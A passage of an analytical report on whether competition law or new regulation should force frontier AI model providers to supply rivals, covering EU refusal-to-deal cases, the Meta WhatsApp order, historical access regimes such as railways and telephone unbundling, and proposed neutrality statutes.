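| Keeps a model for its own use and never sells access | Yes | *Bronner* |
| Sells access at prices that squeeze rivals | No | *TeliaSonera* |
| Sells access but treats its own application better | No | *Google Shopping* |
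| Sells access widely but turns away a new toolmaker | Probably not | *Android Auto* |
| Cuts off a toolmaker that it used to supply | Probably not | *Android Auto* |

Under the first row, a company that sells its best model to everyone takes on duties it could avoid by keeping the model to itself. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which it gave to a small number of organisations for defensive security work, would fall somewhere in between. If a dominant provider expected to have to supply every rival, it might release its strongest models more selectively, and customers who don't compete with it would lose access too.

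### Windsurf and Cursor under European law

Even if, contrary to the evidence, Anthropic had been dominant when it cut off Windsurf, and OpenAI when it gave notice to Cursor, each customer would still have to show that losing the model could harm competition, though not that it needed the model to survive. Alternatives matter again here. Fahraeus and Preti cite economic research finding that a refusal is less likely to shut rivals out when they can do without the input. The Italian court seems to have agreed in practice. Although it no longer had to ask whether Android Auto was indispensable, it found that JuicePass had no real alternative, because drivers could use other apps only while parked.

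Cursor would have struggled to show that it needed OpenAI's models, because it also offered Claude and Grok and, by its own account, OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of its traffic. Windsurf could point to the users who left when it lost access to Claude, but it kept others by offering other models, and several competing coding tools remained.

Both customers would have a better chance on justification in Europe than in an American court, where any conceivable reason other than excluding a rival can defeat the claim. The dominant firm has to offer and support a justification, and the authority then has to show why it should fail. Anthropic said it was short of computing power. The Court of Justice accepted in *Android Auto* that a shortage of staff could be relevant, so a real shortage of chips presumably would be too. But Anthropic would have to produce evidence of the shortage,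 and probably explain why Windsurf should bear so much of it.

OpenAI feared that SpaceX would use its models' answers to train Grok. Such training would threaten OpenAI's investment more than the security of its API, so the fear doesn't fit neatly within the justifications the Court listed. Fahraeus and Preti still expect dominant firms to raise investment and property rights at this stage, now that *Bronner* no longer protects them earlier. Even if a court accepted the fear as legitimate, it would probably ask whether a less drastic measure than a cut-off would have addressed it. The agreement OpenAI reached with SpaceX in December suggests that one would have.

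### Zapata Sevilla's case for a strict standard

Even before *Android Auto*, Zapata Sevilla thought the courts were too willing to order access. He starts from the legal scholar Nicolas Petit's view that big technology companies are monopolists in their core markets but compete fiercely with one another for new ones. For example, Microsoft used OpenAI's models to compete with Google in search, and Google added AI to its office software to compete with Microsoft. Petit would restrain these companies in the markets they dominate but mostly leave them alone in the markets they are still competing for. Zapata Sevilla places general-purpose models in the second group.

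Zapata Sevilla's main argument is that an order to share a model brings more competition now among the applications built on it, but reduces the reward for investing in the next model. Some scholars answer that big technology companies have already earned enough from their monopolies to cover their research. Zapata Sevilla replies that their failures, such as Windows Phone and Google Plus, must be counted along with their successes. If a company profits only from its successful projects and has to share those, it will attempt fewer projects.

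He would relax *Bronner*'s indispensability requirement rather than simply restore it, and would focus on the reason for the refusal. He accepts that the requirement may be too strict for digital markets, where no law or physical limit prevents someone from building an alternative. A refusal would be illegal only if excluding competition were its sole plausible explanation, as when a company gives up profits today to weaken a rival later. The model for this test is *Aspen Skiing*, the American case about the joint ski pass.

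This proposal does not accurately describe European law after *Android Auto*. The Court relaxed the indispensability requirement, as Zapata Sevilla suggested, but did not replace it with a test of intent. A dominant firm that built its platform for others needs a good reason to refuse access, and an innocent reason may not be enough. His own account of the technology further weakens his proposal, because he argues that general-purpose models are turning into digital platforms where developers and users meet, and cases about such platforms fall outside *Bronner*.

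The argument is stronger as policy, but it is strongest where the law doesn't apply. While several providers are still competing for the market, none is likely to be dominant, so Article 102 leaves them free to choose their customers. The law applies once one of them becomes dominant, and by then Petit's reason for patience is at its weakest. The concern about investment remains even then, because companies invest partly in the hope of winning. *Android Auto* partly addresses this concern by letting the owner charge, and a provider that sells tokens at a fair price still earns money from every rival it supplies. How much less it would invest is an empirical question, and Zapata Sevilla gives examples but no estimate.

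### AI companies against WhatsApp

In the first big European cases about access and AI, the AI companies were the ones seeking access. Businesses use an API to connect their systems to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, and some used it to offer chatbots there. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose AI assistants from the API starting in January, which would leave its own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one. The French startup Agentik, a Spanish rival and the developer of the Poke.com assistant complained to the European Commission, GDN Online reported.

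Italy's competition authority was the first to act. It was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp, and on 25 November it extended the inquiry to the new terms. It later imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that the ban was exactly the kind of refusal to deal that *Android Auto* covers.

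The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December and warned Meta in February that it might also impose interim measures. In March Meta let the assistants back in for a fee. The Commission decided the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the ban as a refusal of access to "an infrastructure developed for and previously open to third parties". The first half of that phrase comes almost directly from *Android Auto*.

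Meta objected that OpenAI and other huge companies could now use, for free, a service that ordinary European businesses pay for. It called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay," in a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). Meta has a point about OpenAI, which hardly needs the subsidy. But the Commission only restored terms that Meta had chosen before October, and the smaller complainants had built on them. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, without giving details. *Android Auto* permits a reasonable fee, so a lower one might survive the final decision.

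Lawyers disagree about what the Commission will eventually have to prove. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* expects the case to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to AI assistants or just attractive. In *Android Auto*, however, it was enough that the platform was attractive. Steptoe also notes that an authority can establish abuse more easily when a company withdraws access it used to give. The Commission has prepared for both possibilities. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the full text of the decision rejects Meta's claims that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban.

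Meta challenged the order in the General Court in August 2026 (Ferrari and Hirst reported the appeal), and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. The order can last until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first. Meta has some grounds for hope, because when the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health in 2001, the court suspended them within months and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

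OpenAI would benefit from the order against Meta, and two months after that order it told Cursor that it would cut off Cursor's access. In both cases a company opened an API to outsiders, built a product that competed with some of them, and then decided to stop serving those competitors. The cases differ mainly in dominance. The Commission provisionally found that Meta has dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. People can't easily leave WhatsApp because their friends are on it, whereas a programmer can switch from GPT to Claude without losing contact with anyone.

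The case also shows how fast Europe can act. The Commission has imposed interim measures only twice since 2004, and Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* interprets the Meta order as a sign that the Commission wants to act before AI markets settle. The order was quick by the Commission's standards, but it still came almost eight months after Meta's announcement and six months after the investigation began. An order that took this long would have come too late for Windsurf, which had less than a week's notice and whose interruption was over in about six weeks.

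### The Digital Markets Act

The EU passed the Digital Markets Act in 2022 largely because cases like these take so long. It sets out in advance what the biggest platforms must and must not do, so the Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm each time. The Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission designates for particular services from a fixed list. The list includes search engines, operating systems, social networks, messaging services, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not general-purpose AI models.

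AI companies can nevertheless use the Act against the owner of a listed service. On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google how to give competing AI assistants the same access to Android's features as its own assistant, Gemini. Google must carry out most of the measures by 1 August 2027. The rule applies to Google as the owner of Android, not as the owner of Gemini, so a coding company can't use it to demand Gemini tokens.

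Even a listed service may fall outside the Act's specific duties. WhatsApp is a listed service and Meta is its gatekeeper, yet the Commission had to bring the chatbot case under Article 102. The Act requires Meta to let rival messaging services connect to WhatsApp, but Steptoe explains that this duty doesn't extend to AI assistants using the business API.

The Commission reviewed the Act in April 2026 and added no category for generative AI. There is a reasonable case for that decision. The Act's existing categories cover AI built into a search engine, a phone's operating system or a virtual assistant, and the July measures against Google show that this coverage can matter. The Act is also meant for gateways that businesses must use to reach consumers, and it is hard to say which API would qualify while toolmakers can choose among several models.

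The debate about adding one began before the review. In 2023, Philipp Hacker, Johann Cordes and Janina Rochon proposed amending the Act to secure transparency, fairness and access in general-purpose AI. They worried that gatekeepers would use their existing data and customers to build better models, then use those models to strengthen their hold on other markets. Zapata Sevilla objects that stopping large companies from improving their products goes well beyond keeping markets open to challengers. He also thinks mandated access would be hard to end once begun. The rules that opened Europe's telecoms markets more than twenty years ago were supposed to give way to competition, but they have kept expanding.

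A new category for models would do little for a toolmaker by itself, which both sides tend to overlook. The Act's duty to offer business users fair and non-discriminatory access applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks. Legislators would have to add models to the list and also extend that duty to them. They would also have to decide whether OpenAI and Anthropic should count as gatekeepers, since an Act that covered only Google and Microsoft would miss the companies that have cut off coding tools or threatened to.

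The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to sell to anyone, though it does require them to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models.

Member states may have stricter rules than Article 102 for the conduct of a single company, and Germany does. Section 19a of its competition act lets the federal cartel office impose obligations on companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets" without proving that they dominate a particular market. Zapata Sevilla doubts that Section 19a's fixed categories of misconduct fit a refusal to supply a model. Section 20 looks more promising for a small customer because it protects companies that depend on a supplier and have no adequate alternative, whether or not the supplier dominates the market as a whole. If the contract-review company were German, it could at least argue that a model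 it would have to spend six months retesting is not an adequate alternative.

### The Data Act

The EU also regulates switching between suppliers through the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. The Act covers "data processing services", a term broad enough to include most cloud computing and probably many model APIs. A customer must be able to leave on no more than two months' notice. The old provider must then help with the move, normally within 30 days, keep the service running in the meantime and hand over the customer's data. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for any of this.

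Europe's switching rules are meant for customers who want to leave a provider and can't. Legislators were worried about cloud companies that made leaving slow and expensive, so they gave customers the right to start the process. When OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, Constantin pointed out that the rules don't protect customers whose provider ends the relationship. Nothing in them obliges OpenAI to renew a contract or sell Cursor its next model.

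The Act could still soften a cut-off if the customer acted quickly. On receiving notice, the customer could ask to switch and claim help with moving its data while the contract lasted. But moving data is easy for a model customer. The contract-review company, for example, already has its memos, instructions and conversation history. It would want Anthropic to hand over the model, or at least any private variant it had paid to fine-tune, and the Act doesn't require a provider to hand over its own intellectual property or trade secrets.

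## How has mandated access worked in other industries?

Competition law mostly leaves a model provider free to choose its customers, at least until it dominates a market. Lawmakers have sometimes imposed a general duty to supply. American railways became subject to one in 1887, local telephone companies in 1996, and internet providers several times since 2010. Google has been under a court order to share parts of its search engine since December 2025. These duties worked best where a regulator could specify exactly what each customer was owed. Prices caused much more trouble, as did products that kept changing.

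### Railways and undue preference

In 1885 George Rice, an oil refiner in Marietta, Ohio, paid the local railway 35 cents a barrel to carry his oil. Standard Oil, his giant competitor, paid 10 cents. The railway also gave Standard Oil 25 of the 35 cents that Rice paid.

English and American judges had long treated ferries and carters as common carriers, businesses that must serve anyone who pays a reasonable price. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 put a version of this duty into federal law for railways. They had to publish their rates, keep them "reasonable and just", and charge the same for the same service in similar circumstances. The Act also banned any "undue or unreasonable preference". A railway could still charge less per ton for a full carload than for a single barrel, because a full carload cost less per ton to handle.

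Under the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, railways set their own prices, and shippers could complain to a new regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the ICC could reject a rate but not choose its replacement. A railway that lost a case could therefore cut its rate slightly and wait for the next complaint. Congress did not give the ICC power to set maximum rates until 1906.

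Even then, nobody could work out what it cost to carry a particular ton of wheat, because the same track and bridges also carried coal and passengers. The ICC relied heavily on comparing one shipper's rate with another's. That was enough to catch the kind of discrimination Rice suffered, but it was much less useful for deciding whether everyone was paying too much.

Some railways also owned coal mines and competed with the mines they served. Congress responded in 1906 by forbidding railways to carry most goods they had produced themselves. Three years later the Supreme Court let them carry coal from mining companies in which they merely held shares, which made the ban easy to avoid.

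The ICC had more success with shortages. When there weren't enough coal cars, railways divided them among the mines, but some didn't count the cars that carried coal for their own engines against a mine's share. A mine that sold fuel to the railway therefore got extra cars. The ICC ordered the Illinois Central to count them, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910. If a model provider cut off a rival and blamed a shortage of computing power, a regulator could likewise count the computing power used by the provider's own applications.

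The long-term record is less encouraging. In *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965), the economist Paul MacAvoy concluded that the early ICC had helped railway cartels keep rates up, partly because published rates made it easier to catch a member who undercut the others. Congress put trucking under the ICC in 1935, and the agency spent decades restricting new truckers. After Congress deregulated most rail rates in 1980, average inflation-adjusted rates fell for about twenty years, though better technology and longer trains also contributed. The ICC no longer exists, but American railways must still carry freight on reasonable request.

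### Telephone lines and the price of access

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to bring competition to local telephone service, which was a monopoly in most places. A new company could hardly afford to run a wire to every house, so the Act required the established companies to lease out individual parts of their networks, a practice called unbundling. The most important part was the local loop, the pair of copper wires between a home and the telephone exchange.

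The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose the pricing method, and state regulators used it to set the actual prices. They based prices on what the line would cost an efficient company using the best current technology, with the exchanges in their existing locations, rather than on what the established company had actually spent.

Suppose a line cost $1,200 to build, but an efficient company could now build it for $800. If depreciation and a normal profit come to 15 per cent a year, the monthly charge is:

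- **From the original cost:** $1,200 × 15% ÷ 12 = $15
- **From the efficient cost today:** $800 × 15% ÷ 12 = $10

With $4 added for maintenance and overheads, the new competitor pays $14 instead of $19. This stops the owner from charging rivals for its old mistakes, but the owner may never recover money that was sensibly spent at the time. The economist Jerry Hausman added that a competitor could stop leasing a line that turned out to be unprofitable, while the owner was stuck with it. If the price ignores this difference, the competitor gets a valuable option for free. Regulators could allow for the owner's risk by assuming faster depreciation or a higher return, but they then had to decide how large the adjustment should be.

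The Supreme Court upheld the method in 2002, after six years of litigation. By then several companies that had leased lines to sell broadband, including NorthPoint and Rhythms, had gone bankrupt. The end of the dotcom boom was a major cause, but orders that were filled late or not at all, like those behind *Trinko*, also contributed to the failures.

AT&T and MCI did better for a while by leasing everything needed for a complete telephone service. Competitors were serving about 17 million lines this way by the end of 2004. But that year an appeals court struck down the rules requiring these leases because the FCC had not properly shown that competitors needed so much of the network, and the FCC soon stopped requiring the full package. AT&T and MCI stopped seeking new household customers, and two of the regional telephone companies that had leased lines to them bought both companies.

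Studies of how access prices affect investment have reached different conclusions. Willig, Lehr and colleagues (2002), in a paper that AT&T submitted to the FCC, found that established companies invested more where access was cheap, presumably because they faced more competition. Crandall, Ingraham and Singer (2004) found that cheap access discouraged new companies from building their own lines.

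From 2001, Europe required former telephone monopolies to lease their local lines to competitors, at cost-based prices set by national regulators. This policy, called local loop unbundling, spread quickly in Britain after BT put its local network into a separate division, Openreach, which had to treat BT's competitors and BT's own retail business alike. Competitors leased roughly 200,000 lines at the end of 2005 and over five million at the end of 2008. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015), in *Unbundling the Incumbent*, found that unbundling increased the number of British broadband customers only in the early years, but kept improving speeds because competitors installed better equipment at their end of the line.

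Grajek and Röller (2012) found less favourable results in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*. In their study of more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries over ten years, stricter access rules were associated with lower investment, both by individual companies and across the industry.

These findings can be reconciled. The British copper network already existed, so sharing it could bring quick benefits with little risk to future investment in copper. The case against sharing is stronger for unbuilt networks, and in 2003 the FCC exempted most new fibre connections to homes from sharing requirements. A frontier model is more like the fibre than the copper, because its provider must keep spending heavily on the next model.

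### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the idea that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic without favouring some websites over others. The law professor Tim Wu proposed rules for it in 2003, and Ramzanali and Rajan use them as the model for a neutrality rule for AI. The FCC's fullest version, from 2015, banned internet providers from blocking lawful content, slowing it down, or taking payment to give it priority, but still let them manage congestion.

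The FCC avoided the pricing problem almost entirely. It didn't regulate what households paid for broadband, and websites could reach a provider's subscribers without paying for special treatment, so nobody had to calculate what it cost to deliver a film. The FCC enforced the rules by investigating complaints.

The FCC's legal authority was the weak point. Federal law imposes common-carrier duties on a "telecommunications service" but not on an "information service", and Congress never clearly said which one broadband is. The answer changed with the FCC's majority and the courts:

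- **2010:** The FCC adopted rules while still treating broadband as an information service. An appeals court struck down the most important ones in 2014.
- **2015:** The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted stronger rules, which the same court upheld.
- **2017:** A new majority voted to repeal them. The repeal took effect in June 2018 and largely survived in court, but states could pass their own laws, and California did.
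- **2024:** Another majority voted to restore the rules. A federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, suspended them before they took effect and struck them down on 2 January 2025.

The Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an information service. It didn't have to defer to the FCC, because the Supreme Court had told judges in 2024 to interpret unclear statutes themselves. Unless the Supreme Court disagrees, only Congress can bring back federal rules.

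The net neutrality rules were never in force long enough to show much about investment. Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues (2023) compared developed countries and estimated that such rules reduced investment in fibre by 22 to 25 per cent. That seems high for rules that did not regulate household prices, and the countries that adopted them may have differed in other ways. Christopher Hooton (2020) found no effect on investment from the American changes, but he had been chief economist of a trade association for internet companies, which favoured the rules.

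There is better evidence that outsiders can detect discrimination. Li, Niaki and colleagues (2019) found that nearly all the big American mobile networks slowed video. They used a phone app called Wehe, which replays a recording of traffic from a service such as YouTube, then replays it with the contents scrambled so that the network can't recognise it. Both versions contain the same amount of data, so if the recognisable one is slower, the network is probably throttling that service.

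### The Google Search remedy

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through agreements that made it the exclusive search engine on many devices and browsers. The remedy includes sharing its search engine with rivals, although Google had not broken the law by refusing to share it. Mehta rejected harsher measures, such as forcing Google to sell the Chrome browser.

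The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to supply four things to "qualified competitors":

| What Google must supply | Price | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the web pages in its index, with dates and spam scores | Marginal cost | None of Google's ranking algorithms |
| Data from users' searches, used to build two of its search models | Marginal cost | Privacy safeguards first, then at least two releases |
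| Search results, through an API | No worse than any other buyer's | At most 40% of the competitor's American queries in the first year, then less |
| Search text adverts | No worse than any other buyer's | For display only to the person who searched |

Marginal cost here means the extra cost to Google of supplying the data, excluding the cost of building the search engine. The court tied the price of results and adverts to what other customers pay, which avoided having to calculate a cost. Google must also give competitors the same speed and reliability as its other buyers, though not necessarily the same as it provides for its own search page.

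The falling cap is unusual. Each licence to use Google's results lasts five years, and the court expects competitors to use that time to build their own search engines. This partly answers Google's objection, in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, that sharing would discourage rivals from building their own products. Google also says sharing would put Americans' privacy at risk.

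AI companies qualify because Mehta didn't want Google to carry its dominance from search into chatbots. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) limits this to AI products that mainly answer questions on a wide variety of topics. It names OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble renewing their certification each year. An applicant must also meet security standards, pose no risk to national security, and have a plan to invest and compete in or with the markets for search or search adverts. The contract-review company and a coding tool would almost certainly fail that last requirement. The judgment doesn't entitle anyone to Google's Gemini models.

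A technical committee of five experts supervises all this at Google's expense. It can interview Google's staff, inspect its source code and investigate complaints. Mehta quoted a warning from *Trinko* that no court should impose a duty to deal that it can't "adequately and reasonably supervise". The 2002 settlement in the American case against Microsoft also set up a technical committee. Microsoft had to give rivals technical documents about how Windows communicates with servers. The documents were so poor at first that the court extended its supervision from 2007 to 2011.

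The Google remedy has also started slowly. It took effect on 3 February 2026 and runs for six years. The first three committee members negotiated their contracts from January to March and started work on 30 March, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). In early May there was still no procedure for certifying competitors. The committee had asked in early April to interview someone at Google about data security, and a month later Google still hadn't named anyone. The plaintiffs expected competitors to get access in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest.

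Then the two sides disagreed about how much Google could see of what its rivals told the committee. Competitors have to submit their plans for competing with Google, and Google wanted its outside lawyers to receive those plans automatically. Mehta worried that this would make rivals reluctant to talk to the committee, so he required Google to show a good-faith belief that it needs such material to assess an application (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Order*, 29 May 2026). In August the parties were still discussing who would protect the committee's staff from legal costs, according to a joint report published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

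Google could still avoid sharing anything. In May, Mehta refused to suspend the duties because the harm to Google was still months away, but MLex (2026) reports that he required 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again. Google has appealed the monopoly ruling, and if it wins, the basis for the remedy disappears. The government and the states have also appealed, to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December.

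Sumit Sharma still prefers the US search remedies to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which he says has given Google too much freedom to decide how to comply (*Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Tech Policy Press). From January 2027, companies that license Google's search data under EU rules must pass external audits. But DuckDuckGo asks who will check the costs that Google reports for itself, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*.

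### Does a frontier model meet the conditions?

These cases suggest four conditions that make a duty to supply workable: a stable product, quality that outsiders can measure, a known cost, and a regulator that stays in place. No regime met all four perfectly, and frontier models meet them less well than most of these cases did.

| | Rail freight | Copper telephone line | Broadband | Google's search results | Frontier model |
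|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Only until a version retires |
| Measurable quality | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for speed and blocking | Partly | Speed yes, answers partly |
| Known cost | No, so the ICC compared rates | Estimated, after long disputes | Not needed | Not needed, because the price follows other buyers' | Running cost perhaps, training cost no |
| Standing regulator | Yes, but weak until 1906 | Yes | Yes, but its authority kept changing | A committee for six years | None |

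Copper phone lines were a more stable product than AI models are. A line leased in 1997 did much the same job in 2004, whereas OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 sixteen months after releasing it. A regulator could require access to a particular version, but a toolmaker whose rivals have the next version would soon want that one instead.

**Measurable quality.** Anyone can time a model's answers or count failed requests. To check the answers themselves, a tester could use Wehe's method and send the same programming tasks through a rival's account and an ordinary one. Because models vary from one attempt to the next, the tester would need about 1,400 tasks per account, by the usual statistical standards, to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 70 to 65 per cent. At 43 cents a task, the price of one risk memo, the test would cost only about $1,200.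 But it would miss a limit that affects only a few requests, like the hidden one that Anthropic put on Fable 5.

**Known cost.** A provider can estimate what it spends on computing to produce a million tokens, although outsiders can't easily check. Training costs are harder to divide up, because the same model serves every customer and the provider's own applications. Technical progress also means that the telephone method can set a price too low for the provider to recover what it spent. In the earlier example, a provider spends $1 billion on training and $1 per million tokens on running the model, so it needs $2 per million to break even on 1,000 trillion tokens. If an efficient company could train an equally good model a year later for $250 million, the telephone method would give a price of $1.25. A provider that sold all its tokens at that price would lose $750 million. Tying the price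 to what other customers pay, as the Google judgment does for search results, avoids that calculation but doesn't help if everyone is paying too much.

No American agency has the power to make a model provider supply a competitor. Congress could create a permanent regulator with that power, but judging by the ICC's history, it may end up protecting the industry it regulates. A temporary body like Google's committee avoids some of that danger but takes time to set up. Even on the plaintiffs' most optimistic timetable, Google's competitors would have waited about a year after the final judgment for their first access. A customer who waited that long after the release of the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would have had about four months left to use it.

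## What would a duty to supply frontier models require?

A legislature that wanted to make model providers supply their rivals would have to decide which companies to cover, what they must supply and at what price, what exceptions to allow, and who would enforce the duty. The most complete proposal is the sample statute that Ramzanali and Rajan attached to their January 2026 paper. A month later, Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, proposed "Neutral Inference" (inference means running a trained model to answer requests), a set of duties that would apply only to providers acting as gatekeepers. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek suggested that governments borrow a non-discrimination rule from public utility law.

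| | Ramzanali and Rajan | Besanson and Celani | Vipra and Korinek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who offers a foundation model | Providers that rivals depend on and can't easily replace | Leading developers, if they become important enough |
| What they owe | Equal treatment of similar customers, including their own applications | Equal service quality, records of how models choose tools, and fair terms | Access without undue preference, and reliable service |
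| Price | The provider's choice, but the same for similar customers | The provider's choice, on non-discriminatory terms | Perhaps a cap, or prices that a regulator approves |
| Exceptions | Foreign adversaries, sanctions, legal orders, fraud and security | Differences that cost or risk explains | Not spelled out |
| Enforcement | Left open | Regular audits, interim orders, and penalties tied to revenue | A regulator, possibly with power to license providers |

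### The neutrality statute

Ramzanali and Rajan took their central rule from the Communications Act of 1934, which governs telephone companies. A provider may not make any "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability or the versions of a model they can use. The provider's own applications and the companies it has invested in count as customers. OpenAI could not give Harvey, the legal software company it part-owns, better terms than the contract-review company if the two were similarly situated.

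A provider could still charge more for a faster service. As Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains, it would only have to treat everyone who buys the same tier alike. The sample text also says that a provider may not:

- favour its own applications or affiliated companies when computing power is short;
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once;
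- bundle a model with a product that the model doesn't need;
- use non-public business information from a customer's app to compete with that app.

Providers would have to publish all their prices, including discounts, and their policies on cutting customers off. The contract-review company could then find out whether Harvey pays less. But the few big providers could watch one another's prices, much as railway cartels once did using published rates.

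The statute covers far more companies than it needs to. It has no minimum size, and it defines a foundation model as AI technology that produces "outputs from a given set of inputs", a definition broad enough to include a spam filter. Some of this breadth is deliberate. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a Senate subcommittee in July that the rule should apply to every provider that competes with its customers, regardless of which company is ahead. That would avoid years of argument about which providers are dominant, but it would also burden small developers whose customers can easily leave. A revenue threshold would exempt those developers without weakening the rule much.

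The security exception also needs redrafting. The statute lists things it does not *require* a provider to do, and one is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses a provider from stopping fraud, but the intention was surely to let it refuse service to fraudsters.

Ramzanali and Rajan suggest several possible enforcers, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. They would rather Congress pass a law than the FTC write a rule under its existing powers, which would certainly end in litigation. That preference is sensible, given what happened to net neutrality.

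### Duties only for gatekeepers

Besanson and Celani would wait for evidence that a provider had become a gatekeeper before imposing a duty to supply. The evidence would have to show that many products depend on the provider's service and are costly to move, that the service has outperformed close substitutes for a sustained period, and that the provider sells major applications that compete with its customers'.

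OpenAI and Anthropic clearly meet the last condition. It is doubtful that they meet the second, because the leading models change every few months. Probably no provider would qualify today across the whole market, though one might for a particular kind of work, such as programming.

This design has the advantage of leaving companies alone as long as competition protects their customers. But Besanson and Celani themselves worry about a pattern that regulators call "open early, closed late", in which a provider offers generous access until customers depend on it and then tightens the terms. A duty that begins only after customers have become dependent would come too late for the first of them. Besanson and Celani also don't name the body that would decide when the duty applies to a provider.

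One of their duties addresses a problem that the neutrality statute doesn't mention. A model that acts for a user increasingly chooses which other services to call. An assistant asked to book a hotel, for example, may pick one of several booking services, perhaps one that pays the assistant's developer. Under this duty, a gatekeeper would have to record which services the model could have chosen, which it chose, and whether a commercial deal affected the choice.

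### Utility rules, separation and public supply

Vipra and Korinek's rule resembles the rule for American electricity companies. The Federal Power Act bars undue preference and unreasonable differences in rates, service or facilities, so similar customers who get similar service should pay the same price. Vipra and Korinek would also consider requiring providers to minimise outages and tell customers about them, which would matter to a business that can't switch providers quickly.

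As a last resort, they would consider breaking companies up, as the American government did with AT&T. One of their options would stop investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing power or in applications such as search.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman focus more on the structure of the industry. They propose separating models from applications and having the government supply AI alongside private companies. Under full separation, Anthropic would have to choose between selling Claude and selling Claude Code. OpenAI could not have tried to buy Windsurf, and SpaceX could not own both Grok and Cursor, so the disputes over Windsurf and Cursor would not have arisen in the form they did.

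Separation removes the provider's reason to discriminate, so nobody has to measure response times. But it would also force OpenAI to part with ChatGPT, its best-known product. The boundary between model and product is also hard to draw, because a model that can write and run software already does much of what a coding tool does. A public supplier would be less disruptive and would give customers an alternative if private providers refused them. The contract-review company would benefit if the public model wrote good memos, but a coding company would benefit only if the government kept up with the frontier.

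### Bills in Congress

The closest bill introduced since these proposals concerns access to online platforms rather than to frontier models. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, and it is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would let people appoint an outside AI agent to shop, post or manage settings for them on large online platforms, on the same terms as if they did it themselves.

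The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers consumer services with more than 50 million American customers and explicitly includes AI services, so ChatGPT would probably qualify. But the draft gives an agent no more access than its user has. A user's agent could therefore operate the user's ChatGPT account, while a toolmaker could not demand GPT tokens to serve its own customers. Model developers might even benefit, because shops and social networks would have to admit the agents that developers sell.

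The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in March, concerns disclosure about how developers build, train and deploy their models, according to *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Four months later, Ramzanali was still asking Congress to consider a neutrality rule.

### A seven-day audit

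To check that a provider gives outsiders the same quality of service, Besanson and Celani suggest comparing the service its own application receives with what similar outside customers receive over a rolling seven days. Their example of a warning sign is a gap of more than 15 per cent in response times or in the share of requests denied. A request counts as denied if the provider's computers turn it away, for instance because the customer has reached its usage limit, but not if the model declines it on safety grounds.

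The audit examines the slowest requests because an average may not reveal the long delays that annoy users. If the 95th percentile is four seconds, 95 of every 100 requests finish within four seconds.

Suppose that the provider's own coding tool has a 95th percentile of 4.0 seconds over the week, and an outside tool that buys the same model has one of 5.6 seconds. The raw gap is 40 per cent. The auditor then keeps the provider's requests as they are and narrows the outside requests, step by step, to those that resemble them:

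| Outside requests included | 95th percentile | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5.6 seconds | 40% |
| Same type and length of task | 5.2 seconds | 30% |
| Also the same region and hour of day | 4.8 seconds | 20% |
| Also the same tier of service | 4.7 seconds | 18% |
| Also equal use of stored text and equal distance to the model | 4.4 seconds | 10% |

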